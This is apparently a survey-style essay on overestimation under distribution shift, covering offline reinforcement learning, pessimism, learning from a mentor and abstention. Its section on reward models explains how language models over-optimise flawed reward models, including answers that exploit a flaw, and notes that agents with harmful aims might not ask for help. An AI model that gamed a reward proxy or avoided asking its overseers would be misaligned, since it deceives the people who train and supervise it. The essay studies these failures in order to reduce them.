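| 20 | 1.87 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | almost 100% |

With 20 untried actions, the program almost always chooses one of them over the tested action. The chosen action's estimated value is about 1.87, but its actual value is 0, even though no individual estimate was biased.

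Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that anyone who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed. The effect is weaker when one option is clearly better than the rest. In a simulation of three options with errors of standard deviation 1, the average disappointment was 0.85 when all three were equally good, 0.54 when their true values were 1 apart, and 0.07 when they were 3 apart. These figures come from a correction published in 2007. The original figure for a separation of 1 was 0.22, so disappointment falls more slowly with separation than Smith and Winkler first reported.

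They proposed a Bayesian remedy, which moves each estimate towards what is typical for options of its kind. If the true values of untried actions average 0 with a standard deviation of τ, the adjusted estimate is

estimate × τ² / (τ² + 1)

where the 1 is the variance of the errors. With τ = 0.5, an estimate of 1.87 shrinks to 0.37, and the program correctly prefers the tested action. With τ = 1 it shrinks only to 0.93, and the program still chooses wrongly.

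The analyst therefore needs a good value for τ. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis can estimate it from the options themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, identifies this as the approach in Smith and Winkler's paper. In the example, the 20 estimates would have a variance of about 1, which the errors alone account for, so τ must be close to 0. But this calculation also requires the size of the errors, which a model often greatly underestimates outside its training data.

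### Errors passed from state to state

Most decisions have consequences later on, so the agent estimates the value of an action as the total reward that will follow it. A reward t steps later counts for γᵗ times its size, where γ is a discount factor such as 0.99. The value of action a in state s is written Q(s, a). A common method, Q-learning, repeatedly applies the Bellman update to every entry in the log:

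new Q(s, a) = r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′)

The log supplies the reward r and the next state s′, but the training target uses the highest value over every action a′ possible in s′, including actions missing from the log. The optimizer's curse therefore affects the training target itself.

Suppose all rewards are zero, so every true value is zero. In each state, the highest estimate for an untried action is 1.87 above the estimate for the logged action. After one update, the logged actions have a value of 0.99 × 1.87 = 1.85. A neural network that raises the values of logged actions also tends to raise those of similar, untried ones. If it raises both by the same amount, the next update gives 0.99 × (1.85 + 1.87) = 3.68. The values finally settle at

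0.99 × 1.87 / (1 − 0.99) = 185

With a discount factor of γ, a constant error of b at each step adds up to b × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = b / (1 − γ), which is 100b when γ is 0.99 and 10b when γ is 0.9.

The values may also never settle. If raising the logged values by 1 raises the highest untried value by 1.02, each round of updates multiplies the accumulated error by 0.99 × 1.02, or 1.0098. A thousand rounds would multiply it by about 17,000.

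*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) gives a small example in which the log contains only perfect behaviour. The example can be described with a delivery van. Delivering a parcel earns 1 and empties the van, while reloading earns 0 and fills it. The log shows a driver alternating between the two. An older method estimates an action's value from logged examples of the same action, and here it has one example of each. At γ = 0.99 it values delivering at 50.25 and reloading at 49.75, whether the van is full or empty. The agent therefore keeps trying to deliver from an empty van, which earns nothing.

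### Worse than the policy that made the log

Fujimoto and colleagues called such mistakes *extrapolation error* and tested how much they matter for neural networks. They used a standard algorithm, DDPG, on several simulated robots, including a one-legged one called Hopper. DDPG is nominally able to learn from data collected by any policy. They trained it on three kinds of log:

- All the experience of another DDPG agent over a million steps, with large random variations in its actions so that the log covered many of them.
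- The experience of a second agent while it was still learning. Both agents trained on exactly the same data, but only the second one chose the actions.
- A million steps by an agent that had already learned the task well.

In all three settings, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data. When the two trained side by side, the performance gap was large in every trial. When trained on the expert's log, the offline agent soon moved away from the expert's actions towards others that it overvalued, and its value estimates rapidly diverged.

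The side-by-side test is the most informative because both agents used the same data and algorithm. An agent that tries an action it overvalues sees the actual result and adds it to the data, but the offline agent can't try actions and never gets that correction. DDPG did learn successfully offline in two much simpler tasks, where 5,000 random steps covered most of what could happen. This supports the view that gaps in the data, rather than offline training itself, caused the failure.

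Kumar, Zhou and colleagues later reported similar failures in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. When the log contained only an expert's actions, a standard algorithm called SAC scored between −1.9 and 0.7 on three simulated robots, while copying the logged actions scored between 107 and 126.

### Choosing only actions like those in the log

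Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), compares only actions that resemble logged ones. It chooses an action in three steps:

1. A generative model trained on the log proposes several actions that are likely in the current state.
2. Another network adjusts each proposal slightly, within a fixed range.
3. A value network scores the adjusted actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest score.

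BCQ imitates the log if it uses a single proposal without adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning if it uses unlimited proposals and a wide range of adjustment. The designer has to choose a setting between these extremes. When Fujimoto and colleagues widened the range on an expert's log, performance fell and the value estimates became less stable.

BCQ also trains two value networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate. If they value an action at 6 and 10, and the lower estimate has a weight of 0.75, the training target uses 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 7. The networks usually disagree more about unfamiliar states, so this weighting steers the agent towards familiar ones.

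In every experiment, BCQ matched or beat the policy that had produced the log. One log had 100,000 steps from an expert whose actions were replaced by random ones 30% of the time and noisy otherwise. BCQ did much better than that flawed expert, while plain imitation did poorly. Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that a simple version, which keeps a table of values instead of a network, does at least as well as the logging policy when actions have no random effects and the log records complete sequences. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2019 follow-up on Atari video games, found that existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had collected the data, and that a version of BCQ did best.

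Ensembles were less effective at keeping the agent's actions close to those in the log. Fujimoto and colleagues trained 4 or 10 value networks on the expert's log, along with a policy that picked the actions on which the networks disagreed least. If disagreement had measured unfamiliarity perfectly, the policy would have copied the expert. The ensembles stabilised the value estimates, but the policy still chose actions that the expert had not taken.

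### Lowering the values of rare actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method that Kumar and colleagues proposed, lets the agent consider any action but lowers the values of those that are rare in the log. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

α × (average value of the actions the policy favours − average value of the logged actions)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. If each value could be set separately, the result in a given state would be

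value = usual target − α × (policy's share / log's share − 1)

where the shares are how often the policy and the log choose the action. Suppose that in one traffic situation the log has 90% braking and 10% swerving, and the usual targets are 3 for braking and 5 for swerving. The agent's current policy swerves 60% of the time. With α = 0.5, the value of swerving falls to 5 − 0.5 × (0.6 / 0.1 − 1) = 2.5, while that of braking rises to 3.28. Braking now looks better, so the policy moves towards it, and the penalty on swerving shrinks.

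The value of braking may now be slightly too high. If α is large enough, CQL guarantees that the average value over the actions the policy takes will be below the true average, but it doesn't guarantee an underestimate for every action. Kumar and colleagues also tried a stricter version that aims to underestimate every action, but its estimates were further from the truth. Their proof of CQL's guarantee covers tables of values, linear models and some kinds of network, but not deep networks in general. It also assumes that every action has some share of the log. If an action has no share, the formula has no finite answer, and the value depends on how the network extrapolates.

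To check the guarantee in practice, they compared the predicted value of the learned policy with the reward it actually earned. The table shows the predicted value minus the actual reward for Hopper, so positive numbers are overestimates. The ensembles used the lowest value predicted by any member. BEAR is an older method that keeps the policy close to the logged data.

| Policies in the log | CQL | BEAR | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks |
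|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | 66 | 3.7 million | 24,050 |
| Several, mixed | −11 | 1,399 | 15 million | 2,470 |
| Medium only | −7 | 4 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |

Errors this large fit the runaway case, in which each round of updates feeds an error into the next. A single choice among a few noisy estimates can't produce them. Larger ensembles generally reduced the overestimates but did not remove them, and on the medium log an ensemble of 10 networks did worse than one of 4.

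CQL helped most when the log contained data from both good and bad policies. On Hopper, with a mixture of random and expert data, it scored 110.5, while the next best method scored 11.1. On the Atari game Q\*bert, with 1% of the available data, it scored 14,012, while the next best method scored 384. Its advantage was small or absent on many logs from a single policy, and with 10% of the Atari data it did slightly worse than an older method on two of the five games. The method's inventors ran these tests on simulated tasks. The results show that controlling overestimation can make a large difference, but not that CQL's estimates would be safe to rely on in a hospital.

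### The case for pessimism

Lowering the estimated value of actions that the data cover poorly is called pessimism. Jin and colleagues explain why it is a sensible rule even when the errors have no preferred direction. Suppose the analyst has a margin Γ for each action that is at least as large as the error in its estimate. The agent subtracts the margin from every estimate and chooses the action with the highest result. Then

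value of chosen ≥ estimate of chosen − Γ of chosen ≥ estimate of best − Γ of best ≥ value of best − 2 × Γ of best

The agent can lose at most twice the margin on the *best* action, however wrong its estimates of the other actions are. If the best action is the tested one worth 0.5, with a margin of 0.05, the agent loses at most 0.1. An agent that used the raw estimates could lose as much as the margin on the best action plus the margin on the action it chose. If it chose an untried action with a margin of 3, it could lose up to 3.05.

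For decisions with several steps, Jin and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts a margin from its value estimates at each one, so that overestimates don't carry over to earlier states. They prove that how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one depends on how well the log covers the best policy's states and actions. Poor coverage of other actions doesn't increase this shortfall, though it can mislead an agent that subtracts no margin. For problems with a certain linear structure, they also prove that no other method can do much better with the same data.

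An agent can misjudge even actions that appear in the log. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the values of some logged actions are more uncertain than others, and that an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate favours the more uncertain ones. If two actions are equally variable, an estimate from 4 examples has ten times the standard error of an estimate from 400.

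The proof assumes valid margins, which is a strong assumption outside the training data. The van company's straight line had a 95% interval of ±0.02 at x = 3, but its error there was about 300 times as large, so subtracting 0.02 would have made no practical difference. Kumar and colleagues also report that earlier offline methods based on uncertainty estimates generally performed poorly because the estimates were not accurate enough.

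### What pessimism costs

A larger margin protects against bad untried actions but also rules out good ones. If the tested action is worth 0.5 and all 20 untried actions are worth 0, subtracting a margin of 2 from each untried action's estimate reduces the chance of wrongly preferring one of them from 99.9% to 12%. A margin of 3 reduces it to 0.5%. But if one of the 20 is worth 2, its lowered estimate exceeds 0.5 only 31% of the time with a margin of 2, and only 7% with a margin of 3. An agent that could collect new data might try that action and learn its value, but an offline agent will keep avoiding it.

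Some of this loss is unavoidable. Jin and colleagues prove that when the log doesn't cover what the best policy would do, no algorithm can make up for the missing information. But a method can also be more pessimistic than it needs to be.

Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce unnecessary pessimism by making more use of the rewards in the log. The ordinary Bellman update uses one logged reward and then relies on an estimate. Their method, CPQL, instead averages over updates that use one logged reward, two, three and so on, before turning to an estimate. A number λ between 0 and 1 controls how much weight the longer sequences get. If each use of an estimate adds an error of b, the accumulated error in a logged action's value is

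b × γ × (1 − λ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this is 99b for the ordinary update (λ = 0) and 9.9b for λ = 0.9. The larger λ would reduce the overestimate of 185 in the earlier example to 18.5, which a milder penalty could offset. However, the values would then partly reflect what the logging policy did next, even where a better action was available.

Kim and Oh prove that their policy performs at least as well as the one that generated the log, and they report consistent improvements over single-step methods on the benchmark that Kumar and colleagues used. Offline reinforcement learning has progressed from the diverging value estimates of 2018 to methods designed to control overestimation with less unnecessary caution. In theoretical work, Amortila and colleagues show that their disagreement-based regression can prevent misspecification amplification in offline value estimates if the log covers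 the relevant states and actions.

### Reward models for language models

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which scores its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train the reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The comparisons serve as the logged data. As the language model changes, it produces answers unlike any that people compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate.

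The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This is like the earlier choice among 20 untried actions, except that the answers differ in quality. Suppose quality and scoring error are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 20 answers then has an average score of 2.64, of which 1.32 is real quality and 1.32 is error. The score exaggerates the improvement, but real quality continues to rise as n grows.

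Quality falls only if the reward model's largest errors are on bad answers. Suppose one answer in a thousand exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets a score of 10 despite a true quality of −5. The average quality of the chosen answer is 1.03 with n = 10 and 1.13 with n = 100, but it drops to −2.3 with n = 1,000, because a set of 1,000 answers usually contains one that exploits the flaw. A developer who looked only at the scores would see steady improvement as n increased.

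*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this pattern, known as over-optimisation. Having people rate enough answers would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model to label the comparisons instead. They trained smaller proxy models on those labels, then optimised language models against the proxies. Beyond a certain point, further optimisation lowered the scores the gold model gave the language models' answers.

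The measure of optimisation was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained language model and the original one. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. (They are unrelated to the α in CQL.) With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for instance, the score peaks at 1.79 when the divergence is about 20, and is back to zero at about 148. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation but over-optimised by about as much, measured by the gap between proxy and gold scores. The gold model is itself a reward model, so any flaw it shared with the proxies would not show up in these results.

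*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same problem in some newer methods, which train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted how often GPT-4, another language model, preferred the trained model's answers. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length.

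*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the number of comparisons to the formula. It derives an upper limit on the true reward that can be achieved with a given amount of optimisation and preference data, and describes a procedure that reaches this limit. In the paper's experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled data for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. This is good evidence that, when a gold score is available, over-optimisation is regular enough to predict.

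### Why several reward models help only partly

Averaging several reward models reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose each model's errors have a variance of 1, half of it shared by all the models and half independent. Averaging five models reduces the independent part from 0.5 to 0.1, so the total variance is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.77. Among 20 equally good answers, the highest score then exceeds the true value by 1.45 on average, compared with 1.87 with a single model. Even with an unlimited number of models, it would exceed the true value by 1.32.

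Using the ensemble's lowest score instead of its average is a form of pessimism, and it helps when only some of the models score an answer too highly. As with ensembles of image classifiers, it can't correct an error that every model makes. For example, if people in the original comparisons tended to prefer longer answers, every model trained on those comparisons may score long answers too highly.

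### A penalty for leaving the base policy

Developers also limit over-optimisation by penalising the language model for moving away from a base policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The base policy has learned to predict what people write, so staying near it should keep the answers fairly normal. Training then maximises the score minus a constant, c, times the KL divergence from the base policy. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

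base probability × e^(score / c)

Suppose c = 1 and the reward model wrongly scores a harmful answer 5 points higher than every other answer. Training then multiplies the odds of that answer by e⁵, or about 148. In a familiar situation, where the base policy gives the harmful answer a probability of one in a million, the trained model gives it only about 0.015%. In an unfamiliar situation, the base policy may be very uncertain about what a person would do and spread its probability over many answers. If it gives the harmful one 5%, the trained model gives it 89%. The penalty and the reward model's error are the same in both cases.

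Cohen, Hutter and colleagues made this argument in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024). A predictive base policy has to give some probability to possibilities that its data do not rule out, so in a novel situation it may give a noticeable probability to an action that a trusted person would never take. An agent can then take that action with little penalty. The argument is mainly theoretical and does not show how often current language models fail this way. But it identifies a case in which uncertainty makes the system less cautious, because the penalty weakens as the base policy becomes more uncertain. Pessimistic methods become more cautious where data are scarce, because their margins grow there. BCQ may have a weakness related to the one in the base policy. In one task, its value estimates occasionally became unstable after small changes to its settings, and Fujimoto and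 colleagues suspected that the generative model had begun to produce actions unlike those in the log.

Another option is to stop optimising before quality falls. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers can't locate that point in advance, so they call for a fixed limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.) They also claim that going past the limit would lead to loss of control, but this depends on further assumptions about what capable agents would do. The regular curves of 2022 and 2026 don't necessarily show that developers can find the peak in advance, because researchers fitted them using a gold score, which developers don't have for real human preferences. To find the peak in practice, developers would need people to judge the optimised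 model's answers, which are missing from the original comparisons.

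## Agents that learn only from the actions they take

An agent that keeps acting, unlike one that learns from a fixed log, finds out when it has overvalued an action, because it takes the action and sees the result. But it learns nothing about the actions it avoids, so if it undervalues one, the mistake can last indefinitely.

### Why overstated risks last longer

Suppose an agent can choose a safe option worth 0 or an unfamiliar action whose outcomes are normally distributed with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. It tries the action once and drops it for good if the result is below 0. This happens 42% of the time, and the results in those cases average −0.73. The agent then greatly overestimates the action's risk and never sees another outcome that could correct the estimate.

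In the other 58% of cases the first result averages 0.88, which is also wrong. But the agent takes the action again, and the average of its results moves towards 0.2. Over many such agents, the final estimate averages

0.42 × (−0.73) + 0.58 × 0.2 = −0.19

even though each agent's first result was an unbiased estimate of 0.2.

If the action is instead worth −0.2, the first result is misleadingly good 42% of the time. An agent that drops an action as soon as its average result falls below 0 will always drop this one eventually, after four tries on average. But the same rule also makes it drop the action worth 0.2 about 75% of the time, since every further try is another chance of bad luck. Waiting for 25 results before deciding lowers that figure to 16%, but the agent then has to take each harmful action 25 times too.

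Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect. They offered it as another explanation for the caution of people and organisations, which others had attributed to a dislike of risk or change. Someone who repeats what has worked will also look risk-averse. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners that choose a disfavoured option less often instead of dropping it. After 100 more tries, the overestimate of 0.88 would shrink to about 0.21. If an agent with a bad start took the action in only 5 of those 100 rounds, its underestimate of −0.73 would recover only to about 0.05.

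An agent that underestimates a risk can correct its mistake only if it survives. Suppose a manoeuvre saves a van a minute but destroys it 2% of the time. An agent that wrongly rates the manoeuvre as safe will complete it an average of 49 times, each time seeming to confirm the rating, before an attempt destroys the van and shows that the rating was wrong.

### A wrong model that experience never exposes

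An agent can also keep a wrong model because the actions it chooses produce only data that the model fits. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, define the situation in which this becomes permanent. For a single agent, a Berk–Nash equilibrium has two conditions:

1. The agent's actions are the best ones according to its estimated parameters.
2. Those parameters fit the outcomes of its actions better than any others in its model family.

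The second condition uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in White's theory of misspecified models. The parameters minimise the sum, over all actions a, of

(how often the agent takes a) × KL(true outcomes of a ‖ predicted outcomes of a)

An action the agent never takes has a weight of zero, so the parameters can be completely wrong about it without fitting the data any worse. In a game with several players, each player has to meet both conditions.

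One of their examples is a buyer who trades with better-informed sellers. Suppose the sellers' asking prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each item is worth 0.6 more to the buyer than its asking price. The buyer makes an offer, gets the item if the offer is at least the asking price, and learns an item's value only by buying it. The buyer wrongly assumes that an item's value is unrelated to its asking price.

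When the buyer offers 0.6, it gets items with asking prices from 0 to 0.6, which are worth 0.9 on average. It concludes that *all* items are worth 0.9 on average and looks for the offer p that maximises p × (0.9 − p), which is 0.45. That offer gets only the cheaper items, worth 0.825 on average, so the buyer lowers it to 0.41, and so on. The offers settle at 0.4, because items bought at that offer are worth 0.8 on average, and the best offer for items worth 0.8 is 0.4.

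The buyer now earns 0.16 per round. By the buyer's reckoning, going back to 0.6 would earn 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.12, but it would really earn 0.18, the most that any offer can. The average value of the purchases is exactly what the model predicts, so nothing in that average suggests a mistake. (A buyer who compared asking prices with values among the purchases would see the link, but this buyer's model has no parameter for it.)

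This buyer is too cautious about higher offers, but the error can also go the other way. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker wrongly assumes that income is taxed at a flat rate. Suppose the tax rate on the worker's whole income is 1% for every £1,000 earned. At an income of £25,000, the worker pays 25% and expects to keep 75p of the next pound, but would keep only 50p. If 75p is just enough to make extra work worthwhile, the worker stays at £25,000, where the flat rate predicts the tax bill correctly. At £50,000, it would predict a bill of £12,500, when the actual bill would be £25,000. Similarly, a program that chose a van's speed by assuming that harm is proportional to speed would understate the harm of going faster.

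More bills from around £25,000 only make the worker more certain of the 25% rate. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist*, point out that a purely Bayesian agent can never come to give positive probability to a process outside the set it started with. However, when an agent's model is wrong and its actions determine its data, it may cycle between actions rather than settle on one, because each action produces data that favour another.

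### Caution that grows when the models fail

An agent could instead treat its own poor predictions as a reason for caution. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies agents that update their beliefs about a set of models by Bayes' rule but also worry that all of them are wrong. If a model predicts that an action's outcomes have the distribution q, the agent looks for the alternative distribution p that makes the following sum as low as possible:

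average payoff under p + KL(p ‖ q) / λ

This minimum is the action's value under that model, and the agent averages these values over all its models. The second term stops the agent from taking far-fetched alternatives too seriously. The number λ measures the agent's concern about misspecification, and a larger λ lets the agent consider alternatives further from q.

Suppose a model predicts a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 10, for an average of 0.89. With λ = 0.1, the action's value is 0.80. With λ = 0.5, it is −1.47, so the agent prefers a safe option worth 0. In Lanzani's theory, λ depends on the agent's history through a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the agent's models explain past outcomes with how well other distributions could.

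The long-run result depends on how strongly the agent reacts to poor predictions. An agent that attributes too much of its error to chance ends up in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, and one that overreacts ends up preparing for the worst case. Lanzani shows that an agent that weighs the evidence as a statistician would can secure at least its best worst-case payoff in the long run, even if all its models are wrong. An agent with no concern that its models might be wrong can earn less than a safe option would have guaranteed. As evidence, Lanzani cites earlier research in which around 40% of people had beliefs that fitted a simplified, linear tax schedule, but 20% fewer acted on it. The theory predicts a gap of this kind, though people could have other reasons for not acting on a rough belief.

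The theory gives less reassurance about actions the agent has never tried. The agent applies the same λ to every action, but bases it only on evidence from actions it has already taken. Poor predictions about those actions sensibly make the agent wary of untried ones too, but good predictions make it bolder even though they may be no guide to what untried actions would do. Lanzani uses this to explain cycles in monetary policy. A central bank follows a conservative policy that its models explain well, so its concern fades and it moves to a more aggressive policy. The models then fail, and the bank retreats. The bank would therefore take its first aggressive step when its concern was low, even if that step could do irreversible damage.

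This caution also differs from pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, where the margin grows as data become scarce. Here the deduction depends on how bad the outcomes could be under each model, and the agent doesn't specifically target the actions it has tried least. A larger λ also can't make the agent account for a harm that its model rules out. If q gave the loss of 10 a probability of zero, any alternative model that gave it a positive probability would have an infinite divergence from q. Lanzani avoids this by assuming that every model gives some probability to any outcome that can really happen.

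### Asking a mentor before a fatal mistake

If one mistake can be fatal, an agent needs a source of information other than trial and error. Plaut illustrates this in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further assumptions, the agent can only guess which is which, and it can't reverse its choice.

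Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent ask a mentor which action they would take. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the probability of surviving the whole run is the product of these. Even at 99.9% per step, an agent has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Learning theory usually requires only that the average loss per step approach zero, which still allows a low chance of surviving the run. Plaut and colleagues instead require that, as the run gets longer, the agent's chance of surviving all of it approach the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help approach zero.

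The agent also needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*: if the agent in situation x takes the action that the mentor would take in situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step differs from what the mentor's own action in x would give by at most

L × distance(x, x′)

where L is a constant that the agent doesn't have to know.

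Local generalisation alone is not enough. Take situations between 0 and 1, two actions and L = 1, and divide the range into 10,000 sections. In each section one action is perfectly safe, and a coin flip decides which. The other carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, and averages 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks for help 1,000 times in a million steps has no information about at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses wrong in half of those, it takes about 450,000 slightly dangerous actions, and its chance of surviving them all is about

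e^(−450,000 / 40,000)

or 1 in 77,000. The mentor would survive with certainty. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case this happens to any algorithm whose share of steps with a request falls towards zero.

This result no longer applies if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family simple enough for ordinary online learning. (The family must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations are also somewhat random. Both measure how many patterns of actions the family can produce.) The algorithm gives each policy in the family a weight and keeps mistakes rare by lowering the weights of policies that contradict the mentor's answers. At each step it picks a policy at random, favouring those with high weights, and finds the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor chose the action this policy gives. If that situation is too far away, the agent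 asks for help, which limits the danger of each mistake. It also asks at random from time to time to keep the weights up to date.

The guarantee is weak when each situation is described by many measurements. With n measurements and T steps, the upper limit on the share of steps on which the algorithm asks its mentor is about T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. After a million steps, this formula gives 10% for one measurement but 72% for ten, and reaching 10% with ten would take 10⁴² steps. The algorithm might ask less often in practice, since these are upper limits. The algorithm is also only about as safe as its mentor.

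Plaut describes a later result that extends the approach to settings where actions permanently change the agent's situation. The result still relies on the main assumptions, including that the agent can perfectly measure how similar two situations are.

### Abstaining when nobody can help

A mentor may be unavailable or too slow to answer. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent whose only choices are to *commit*, by following a policy it learned earlier, or to *abstain*. Abstaining always earns 0 and gives no information about what committing would have earned. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. An input's distance from a central point, the origin, measures how far out-of-distribution it is. Committing has a positive average reward at the origin, and that average changes by at most L per unit of distance.

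These assumptions let the agent limit the damage from a single try. If L = 1, committing at a distance of 5 can lose at most 5 on average, while committing at a distance of 10,000 could lose 10,000. Liaw and Plaut prove that for some distributions of inputs, an agent that always commits on the first step, however strange the input, can have an infinite expected loss. They also show that if all T inputs lie at a distance of T, no algorithm can guarantee that its average shortfall per step, compared with the best choices, goes to zero. A single try could lose about as much as committing on every step could ever gain, and an agent that never tries may miss all those gains.

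The algorithm always abstains beyond a distance of ln T, where T is the number of steps. For a million steps, this distance is about 14. The algorithm divides the region inside into small cells and commits in each one until the average result there is below zero even after adding a margin for chance and for variation within the cell. The margin reduces the hot stove effect. In the example with an average outcome of 0.2, a margin of 2 would make the agent drop the action after one try only 1.4% of the time, instead of 42%. Outside the region the effect remains in full, because the agent never tries committing there and so never discovers which inputs would have been safe.

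For inputs drawn independently from any fixed distribution, the average shortfall goes to zero as T grows. The theorem is useful mainly when inputs have few measurements, and the algorithm has to know the number of steps, the size of the noise and L in advance. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in their model is absolutely irreparable, because enough further steps can outweigh any finite loss. That suits financial losses better than deaths, because an agent that dies takes no further steps. The mentor model handles the possibility of death by multiplying the chances of survival together.

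Both theorems also assume that risk changes gradually with distance. Plaut's example is a spot on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps once a spot is larger than 3 mm, a 3.1 mm spot is much more likely to be cancer than a 3 mm one, but an agent that compared only their sizes would treat them as almost the same.

### The coin in CoinRun

Researchers have used the video game CoinRun to test whether an agent can tell when to ask for help. The agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, which is always at the far right during training. By the end of training, it collects the coin about 95% of the time. When researchers move the coin elsewhere, the agent runs past it to the right-hand wall, still skilfully avoiding gaps and monsters. They call this *goal misgeneralisation* because the agent has learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

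In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) paired this agent with an expert trained on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose the next action. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared the methods at equal rates of asking for help.

Trinh and colleagues tested five methods in which the agent asked for help when its own action probabilities suggested uncertainty. With all five, the agent collected more coins than it did without help, but it mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall and rarely when it met the coin. Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a detector of unusual inputs, on the raw image and on the agent's internal representation of it, which worked better. Yet asking at random, with the same probability at every step regardless of what was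 on the screen, clearly beat the five uncertainty methods and roughly equalled the detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests brought help earlier, before the agent had missed the coin.

To identify what information was missing, two further programs were trained on the test levels themselves to decide when to call the expert. The program that received the raw image called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one that received only the agent's internal representation called on 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. It had learned to call for help near ledges, where the coin often lay. The agent's internal representation apparently contained no information about the coin. Running right had always been enough in training, so the agent had no need to recognise the coin.

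Plaut reports a follow-up by Czempin and others, which was still under submission. In it, the expert takes over for the rest of the level after the agent's first request. Neither an ensemble nor Deep SVDD beat the baseline of asking at random at the start of a level. The two best methods were asking when the agent's highest action probability was low and asking with a fixed probability at every step. The second of these had also done well in 2024.

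Under the fixed-probability rule, the agent is more likely to have asked for help the longer a level lasts. With a probability of 0.2% per step, it has an 18% chance of asking within 100 steps and an 86% chance within 1,000. An agent that reaches the coin quickly will therefore probably finish the level without asking, while one that misses the coin and gets stuck at the wall will probably ask eventually. The low-probability method may have improved since 2024 for a related reason, because an expert who takes over at the wall has time to go back for the coin.

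A timer works in CoinRun because going to the wall does no harm. If touching the wall killed the agent, help would often come too late, so the experiment doesn't show that timers are safe. It does show that detectors designed for other kinds of shift, such as those common in image classification, can miss an important one. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), more varied training removed the problem. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere in the level. This fix requires developers to know in advance what will change.

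### Costly mentors and familiar-looking dangers

Every request takes a mentor's time, which limits how many agents each mentor can supervise. If 1,000 agents each make 100 decisions an hour and ask for help on 1% of them, the mentors receive 1,000 requests an hour. Plaut replies that developers should not deploy high-stakes agents that they cannot at least partly supervise. He concedes that commercial pressure may lead them to do so anyway, which is one reason to study agents that abstain or, for language models, quit a task. Mentors may also answer too slowly for an agent in traffic, so the agent needs something safe to do while it waits. An agent with harmful aims might not ask at all, so Plaut proposes asking for help as part of training, not as a way to catch misaligned agents after deployment.

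More basically, an agent can ask for help only if something prompts it to. The moved coin in CoinRun would rarely have prompted a request, because it occupied a few pixels of an otherwise ordinary screen. The subprime borrowers of 2006 would rarely have prompted one either, because their credit scores were much like those of earlier subprime borrowers. Suppose a mentor has shown a van's program how to drive on wet roads, and black ice looks exactly like a wet road in its camera images. The measured distance between the two situations is zero, so the program doesn't ask for help and drives on the ice at the speed that was safe on the wet road.

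## Language models' confidence on unfamiliar questions

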